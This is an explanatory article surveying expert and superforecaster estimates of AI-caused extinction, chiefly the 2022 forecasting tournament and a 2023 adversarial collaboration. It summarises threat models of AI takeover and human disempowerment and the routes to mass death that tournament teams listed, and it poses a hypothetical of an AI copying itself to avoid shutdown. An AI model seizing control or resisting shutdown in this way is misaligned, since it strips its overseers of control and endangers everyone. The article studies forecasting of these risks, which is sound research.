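# Expert and forecaster estimates of AI-caused human extinction by 2100

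## What the numbers measure and who gives them

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or otherwise ruin humanity's future, come from surveys, forecasting tournaments and individuals' public statements, and they vary widely. According to *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the median AI expert in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments, gave 0.38%. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and neighbouring fields gave a median of 25% in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026), but they were asked about a broader outcome, "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose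 control over their future.

The estimates of 0.38% and 3% answer the same question, so the gap between them is a disagreement. The gap between 3% and 25% comes partly from disagreement and partly from a difference in the questions asked, and the figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

### The term p(doom)

AI researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes a disastrous outcome for humanity. Which outcome, and by when, depends on the speaker. The "p" stands for probability, here a degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The phrase probably dates from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 led newspapers to cover AI risk.

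Polls on this question go back to the early 1970s, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

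In September 2026, p(doom) became widely debated in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A month later, the economics columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who until then had worried more about climate change, wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), which begins by specifying that he means only human extinction caused by AI.

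Most published figures are less clearly defined than that. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome", and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99%, which implies a hundred times the chance of avoiding the outcome. The same paper lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, says 10–20% but adds that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. Axios points out that some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

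In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King wanted to drop the term "p(doom)" because it conflates three probabilities: that AI kills everyone within five or ten years, that it does so within a century or two, and that it does so if someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work). King also thought that stating a high number had become a way to show membership in a subculture, which gives people a reason to do so regardless of the evidence.

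A commenter under King's post imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who both think humans will very probably lose control to AI but doubt that AI will kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts loss of control as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. They mistakenly believe they disagree about the future, and Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

King's complaint seems right about numbers that people give in interviews and posts. It applies much less to a survey whose respondents all read the same definition, so surveys and tournaments are better evidence than a list of famous people's figures.

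### The four parts of an estimate

To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know four things about each: who gave it, which outcome it is for, by what date, and on what assumptions. The outcomes that people have in mind when they speak of doom are mainly these:

- Extinction: no humans are left. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also counted a fall in world population below 5,000.
- Mass death: the tournament's threshold for a "catastrophe" was the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed more slowly.
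- Collapse: civilisation breaks down, with many survivors and perhaps a later recovery.
- Disempowerment: humans survive but permanently lose control over their future.
- Lost potential: humanity never becomes what it could have been. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the book *The Precipice*, calls the destruction of humanity's long-term potential an existential catastrophe. Extinction is one form of it.

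One rule of probability resolves many of the apparent conflicts. An outcome cannot be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it. "Extinction or permanent disempowerment" includes extinction, so a consistent person gives the combined outcome at least as high a probability as extinction alone. The same is true of a group's medians and means if each member answers both questions consistently. It need not be true between groups, because optimists may give the broader outcome a lower probability than pessimists give the narrower one. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Such a person could accept both the tournament experts' 3% and the survey's 25%.

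Other outcomes overlap only partly. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not act for humans gain effective control of the world, and they might do so without killing anyone. A war with AI-designed weapons might kill billions of people but leave the survivors in control.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, published estimates in 2023 that illustrate the overlap, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. Christiano gave 22% to an AI takeover and 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI. The 20% consisted of 11% for deaths through a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. So in roughly half of Christiano's takeover cases, most people are still alive ten years on. Christiano gave 46% to the broadest outcome, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within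 those ten years, and 15 points of that involve neither a takeover nor mass death. Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome the term refers to.

Extinction by 2036 would also count as extinction by 2100, so Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" within a decade implies over 10% by 2100, more than three times the tournament experts' median. People often give estimates without a date. In the discussion of King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalls that Ord's influential estimates ran to 2100, and another says that most talk of p(doom) now concerns the next ten years or less.

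Changing only the end date can change an estimate a lot. Harford reports that AI systems forecasting for a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

A date also makes a forecast checkable, at least in principle. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who took part in both that project and the 2022 tournament, has long asked forecasters for an objective measure of the outcome and a deadline. Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Survival would also do little to show which forecast was better. A 3% chance of extinction implies a 97% chance of survival, and a 0.38% chance implies 99.62%, so survival to 2100 would favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1.

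Some of the estimates are conditional, meaning they give the probability of one thing assuming that another happens. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, the median probability of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point when judging how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run. A reader who doubts that such machines will ever exist should therefore lower the respondents' probabilities.

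Conditional probabilities also link one outcome to another. In the discussion under the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a commenter who puts AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35% mostly accepts an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover leads to literal extinction in around 25% of cases. Multiplying gives 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, for extinction by that route. (Greenblatt allows 300 years after the takeover for the extinction to happen, so even this 9% has an unusual deadline.)

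### Superforecasters and experts

Most superforecasters earned that formal status by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. The others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasting, and the company behind the site added them to its pool (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters stayed accurate across several years of geopolitical questions, so luck is a poor explanation for their accuracy.

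Most of those questions resolved within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, credited superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons" in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. The tournament gives some reason for this caution. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was clear past data, for example on global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions about AI and other risks that resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential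 Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

Researchers in this area often call superforecasters "generalists", as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) do in *Conditional Trees*. The word means only that they do not specialise in AI, and it does not always fit. Peter McCluskey, who entered the 2022 tournament as a superforecaster, felt as well informed about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with there.

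"Expert" covers at least three kinds of people. An AI researcher builds or studies AI systems and may never have thought much about extinction. An AI safety specialist works on preventing AI disasters. A policy scholar may know a lot about governments and arms control but little about machine learning. McCluskey, who met only a fraction of the tournament's 169 participants, had the impression that it had chosen its experts for respectable publications on AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Murphy and colleagues' panel of 339 experts instead consists of highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people from policy organisations.

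The choice of experts matters more for some questions than for others. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between types of expert on the pace and effects of AI progress. The groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 differed widely on catastrophe. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI gave that option 18%, participants in two conferences on AGI gave it 24%, members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6%, and the field's most cited authors gave it 8%. The samples were small, and only 26 of about 250 Greek members replied, so some of the gap may reflect who chose to reply.

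AI safety specialists often enter the field because they are worried about AI. The organisers of the 2026 survey make the same point about their own respondents, who were attending a summit on existential risk. One commenter adds that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to go into AI safety, and that those who care mainly about the harms of present systems tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The specialists' median therefore cannot be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general, though people who have studied a danger closely may have good reason to worry.

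Even within one group, the headline figure depends on how the answers are summarized. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the average, and a few extreme answers can change it a lot. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines able to do most human jobs existed, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. In the 2026 survey, nine of the 59 respondents gave a probability of 70% or more, which helped raise the mean to 34%, nine percentage points above the median.

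## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The figures of 3% and 0.38% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast and debated threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Philip Tetlock and the other organisers hoped that specialists would contribute knowledge and superforecasters skill with probabilities, and that months of discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer. The estimates did not converge, and the tournament is now best known for that disagreement.

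### Who took part and what they did

The organisers looked for people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, and who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasts in a randomised trial.

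Two analysts independently used applicants' publication records and work histories to decide who was an expert and in what field, and a third settled disagreements. A "domain expert" on a question is someone whose field matches it, so the domain experts on AI are the 29 or 30 AI experts who answered the AI questions. The organisers warned that the people who signed up could not be taken to represent all experts in their fields.

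The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, swaps these two numbers. That must be a mistake, because she reports in the same write-up that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

Participants first worked alone, writing down their probabilities and reasons. They then joined teams made up either entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's written summary of its arguments. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

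The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. They also gave prizes for explanations that persuaded other participants and improved their forecasts, hence the word "persuasion" in the tournament's name. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers assigned each participant at least 15 to discuss.

Participants estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction (a human population below 5,000) and AI-caused catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years) by 2030, 2050 and 2100. With a world population of about eight billion, a catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths. An event that killed 99% of humanity would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

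### The forecasts

These are the median answers for AI, as Hadshar reports them:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

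The relative gap between the two groups is smaller for later dates. The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at one in a million. They placed more than nine-tenths of the risk up to 2100 in the second half of the century, compared with a bit under two-thirds for the AI experts.

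Relying heavily on the smallest of these numbers would be a mistake. Ezra Karger, who led the study, says in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that researchers do not know how to get people to make good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that all the figures could be too high or too low. Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand event.

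Dividing each group's median extinction estimate by its median catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone, though the ratio of two medians need not match anyone's actual opinion. For 2100, the ratios are similar, at about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, so for the century as a whole the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all. For 2050, the ratios are 4% for the superforecasters and 22% for the AI experts, so the groups also disagree about how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone.

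The tournament covered other dangers too, so one can see where AI ranked. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

(The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. The funders worried that open discussion of engineered pandemics might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers kept that question out of the main event.)

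Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly all of it. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results gives the nuclear experts' median for extinction through nuclear war as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction through AI, the expert estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups therefore considered AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

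The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, though, the experts were more pessimistic about extinction from nuclear war by nearly the same factor as for AI. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Some of the gap on AI may therefore come from a more general difference in how fragile people think humanity is, or in how they handle small probabilities, rather than from their views on AI.

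Toby Ord's 2020 estimates are quite different from the tournament's. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 0.1% from nuclear war, so his estimate for AI was a hundred times as high. Existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than the one used in the tournament, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 20% and 9%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger mistakenly recalls the 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates for AI. The organisers asked about the total as a separate question, and the superforecasters' medians for the named causes of extinction add up to less than 0.5%, about half of their total. Medians for separate causes do not have to add up to the median for the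 total, and the total includes causes that were not named. But people may also give a rounder and larger number to a vague question about the end of humanity than their estimates for individual causes would justify.

### How to score a forecast for 2100

A forecasting tournament normally rewards accuracy once the outcome is known. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast of p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q therefore expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

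The scoring rule gives forecasters no practical incentive to be accurate about extinction by 2100. Participants would have had to wait 78 years for their scores, and nobody would be alive to pay them if extinction occurred. If humanity survived, a forecast of 3% would earn a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% a penalty of about 0.00001, a difference too small to motivate extra effort.

Instead, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had set out a few months earlier. On each question with a date beyond 2030, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The organisers could check those predictions as soon as the answers were in, and they rewarded the participants who came closest. A participant who put the probability of human extinction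 from AI at 20% but expected superforecasters to say 1% could report both numbers, and only the 1% would affect the reciprocal score.

Karger and colleagues use game theory to argue that skill at predicting opinions can help with forecasts about the year 2100. In the basic version, an organiser randomly divides proven forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The members know that the other team consists of careful people looking at the same evidence, so the best way to predict its forecast is to study the evidence carefully themselves. If everybody does this, nobody can gain by doing something else, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

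Reciprocal scoring can also reward lazy guessing. If forecasters all expected each other to write 1% without thinking, each would score well by doing the same. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem with a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest, and so have no reason to pick the ones they like best. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call reciprocal scores a "silver-standard" measure and advise treating them with caution because they are an imperfect substitute for accuracy.

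Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. If all the careful people share a mistake, reciprocal scoring gives full marks for predicting it, and shared mistakes seem especially likely about an event that has never happened.

Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than the rest. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for 5 AI experts. The median for these experts was less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, and was also below the median for all superforecasters. The drop was proportionally smaller for AI catastrophe, where the top-fifth medians were 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

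If good reciprocal scores are a sign of good judgement, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar gives a reason to doubt that they are, at least when comparing superforecasters with experts. The superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting superforecasters' answers, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored better because they know how their colleagues think.

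That objection does not directly explain why the best-scoring *experts* were also less worried. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this could produce the pattern even if the worried and unworried experts had equally good judgement. If experts assumed that superforecasters shared their views, the unworried ones would have guessed the superforecasters' low median fairly well, and the worried ones would have guessed too high. In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues (2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

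The paper's interpretation is less charitable to the worried side. Those participants made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and the paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. Both explanations fit the data, and five people are too few to decide between them. Later results also give little support to the low estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), accuracy on the questions that had resolved by 2025 was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

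### What the teams argued about

Each team summarized its members' reasons, and Hadshar collects the arguments from the summaries. These arguments give a better idea of the dispute than the medians do.

The most common argument against AI extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. An AI that wanted resources or wanted to avoid being switched off would have no reason to search every small island and jungle village. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would not bother to exterminate because they are no threat to it.

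Teams also expected humans to fight back. An AI planning to kill everyone would first need chips, mines and robot factories, and the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers might destroy these while the AI was still acquiring them. Others thought that AI would strengthen defences as well as attacks, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

In support of higher estimates, teams listed ways an AI could kill very large numbers of people, such as engineered diseases, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains, self-replicating nanomachines, or a technology nobody has thought of yet. They also argued that an AI that could do AI research might improve itself faster and faster until people could no longer follow what it was doing, and that a single careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

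Some of the arguments for extinction do not require an AI to hunt down remote populations. One team imagined an AI that lowered the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, regardless of the effect on living things. Another pointed out that computers run better in the cold, so an AI might cool the planet until humans could not live on it. Even if an AI had no reason to hunt down a tribe in Papua New Guinea, the tribe would still need air. The argument that remote people would survive is therefore strong against deliberate killing but weak against extinction as a side effect, and how much it should lower an estimate depends on which seems more likely.

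The extinction estimate also depends heavily on the 5,000-person threshold. A forecaster could expect AI to kill billions and take permanent control of the planet, and still give a low probability of "extinction" because enough islanders would survive. A commenter under Hadshar's post noticed this and wondered what probability the participants would have given for existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control, guessing that it would fall between the figures for extinction and catastrophe. It could just as well be higher than both, because humans might lose control without a tenth of them dying. The tournament had no question on this. Someone who worked on the follow-up research guessed in a reply that the organisers chose extinction and mass death because they are easier to define precisely.

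The teams also disagreed about whether anyone would build an AI capable enough to pose this risk. Sceptics argued that existing methods might need another fundamental breakthrough, and that AI enthusiasts had a long record of promising too much too soon. Their opponents pointed to recent systems such as GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to.

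Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who felt as well informed as the experts, found that many other superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his guess that about half of the disagreement over whether AI will have a big impact this century came from different views of how powerful it will become. There was less disagreement about whether AGI would arrive at all, and most superforecasters and most experts thought it probably would by 2100.

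The remaining arguments concerned human choices. Some participants trusted that people would never give an AI control over nuclear weapons, and that governments would regulate AI if the danger became clear. Others expected people to hand over one critical system after another for efficiency, and militaries to do so to make decisions faster. Some were reassured by the growth of AI safety research, but one team replied that it was not keeping pace with AI systems. These disagreements are at least as much about institutions as about machines, and a background in machine learning does not obviously qualify anyone to settle them. That is one reason to take the superforecasters' views on AI seriously, even though most of them had no special training in the subject.

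### Why discussion changed so little

After four months of discussion, with financial incentives to persuade others, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal, unbiased reasoners. Such reasoners should treat a well-informed opponent's disagreement as evidence, and their views should move closer together.

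Many participants blamed the discussion. In comments that readers collected under Hadshar's post, one participant said that only about a third of their group joined in, and that a teammate thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. This participant believed the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, and said they were not one. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible, and saw someone forecast that fewer than a hundred more humans would ever live. A third had a better experience, and found that the best discussions came in the later stages.

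Careless answers like these have a limited effect on the medians, especially in a group of 88. They are a bigger concern for the 29 AI experts, and an even bigger one for the claim that the groups considered each other's arguments fairly.

The tournament's format made it hard to discuss arguments properly. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describe teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the recipient had forgotten the details. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Another said that no discussion in a comment thread had ever changed their mind, and kept wishing for a call. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions and should have concentrated on a few cruxes, such as how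 suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. McCluskey's main success was with a teammate who could not see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed the teammate to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable.

According to another commenter there, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that experts who volunteer for months of argument about existential risk, and stay to the end, are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. This is speculation, but losing half the experts does make it harder to know whom the remaining experts represent. Many of them also had links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

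The background material for the AI question may also have influenced people. It listed earlier estimates, and a commenter under Hadshar's post counted seven, four of them exactly 5%. People often shift their answers towards a number they have just seen. One participant, who had put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others took Ord's 10% for the most extreme respectable opinion and did not dare to go above it. The list might explain why the experts' median was 3% rather than 0.5% or 15%, but it cannot by itself explain why the two groups differed, since both saw it.

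Karger doubts that a better debate would have produced agreement. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he points to a follow-up project in which people with opposing views spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and came to understand each other's arguments, but still hardly converged. The tournament's poor discussions were a real flaw, but probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

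Events after October 2022 did not quickly change minds either. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the institute went back to a few of the participants in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, and that most of them kept their forecasts. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, reacted more strongly, raising their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a Metaculus question opened in August 2024, uses the same threshold for extinction as the tournament. The 76 people who have forecast on it put the chance at 2%, which is between the estimates of the tournament's two groups and closer to that of the experts.

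### Where the participants would spend money

The organisers also asked everyone, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the different risks. The resources were an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

In both surveys, both groups gave AI the largest share of the extra money and of the new researchers. They also gave it the largest share of the $50 billion, except that after the tournament the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI risk was underfunded at the time. If so, a superforecaster could want nuclear safety to get more money than AI in total and still give the next $10,000 to AI.

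These answers are compatible with an estimate as low as 0.38%. The superforecasters thought AI more likely to cause extinction than any other danger on the list, and a 0.38% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of about 30 million lives. The probabilities don't show whether the money would do any good. If nobody knew how to make AI safer, even the experts' estimate of 3% would be a poor reason to spend the next $10,000 on reducing the risk from AI.

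## The 2023 debate between worried specialists and sceptical forecasters

Many people blamed the stalemate in the 2022 tournament on hurried, anonymous discussion. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people much better conditions for discussion, to see whether the disagreement about AI would shrink and, if not, why it persisted. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

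### The participants and the question

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed about the risk. The eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first of these concerned participants. Several of the concerned group also had good public records on short-range forecasts, so both groups included experts and skilled forecasters.

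Because of this selection, the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts or superforecasters in general. The project is better evidence of whether such a gap can close, and why it might not.

Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse counts as unrecoverable if either world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below 1 million for at least a million consecutive years. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. One sceptic calculated that the GDP threshold implies that the economy shrinks by more than 99% and at least 85% or so of the people alive die. The definition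 is much narrower than Toby Ord's, and Ryan Greenblatt objected that its focus on extinction leaves out other extremely bad outcomes.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170. By the end, the most worried sceptic was close to the least worried member of the other group, but typical members of the two groups were still very far apart.

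Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, which happened in the weeks after GPT-4 was released. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One sceptic doubled an estimate only because most other people's were higher.

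The two groups disagreed about whether AI would kill billions of people, not only about whether anyone would survive. The organisers checked this by also asking for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics thought mass death about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone explains part of their low estimates. It doesn't explain most of the gap between the groups, because the concerned median for mass death was still 32 times the sceptics' median.

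Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls.

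At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups said the sceptics' case rested on the number of steps between present AI and extinction, the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real-world evidence, and humanity's record of controlling dangerous technologies. They said the concerned group's case rested on rapid AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, and competition that makes developers careless.

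The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first item on that group's own list, which was that *survival* would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A commenter pointed this out under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. The omitted item was close to the centre of the dispute, so the sceptics may have understood the separate arguments better than the outlook behind them. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people thought the other side had misunderstood them.

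Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The project does rule out the simplest version of that explanation, in which superforecasters give low numbers because nobody has explained the danger to them.

### What might change their minds by 2030

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. The participants forecast 33 of these in about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four questions, one of which had a deadline of 2070. For every question, they estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did.

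A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts existential catastrophe at 20%. Alice sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would then raise the estimate to 28%. This fixes what Alice should believe if it doesn't happen, because the two possibilities have to average back to the present estimate:

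0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

Alice's estimate has a 35% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, so the expected size of the change is 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 points.

The organisers did not score cruxes in percentage points, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They measured the distance between a new estimate p and an old estimate q as

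D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

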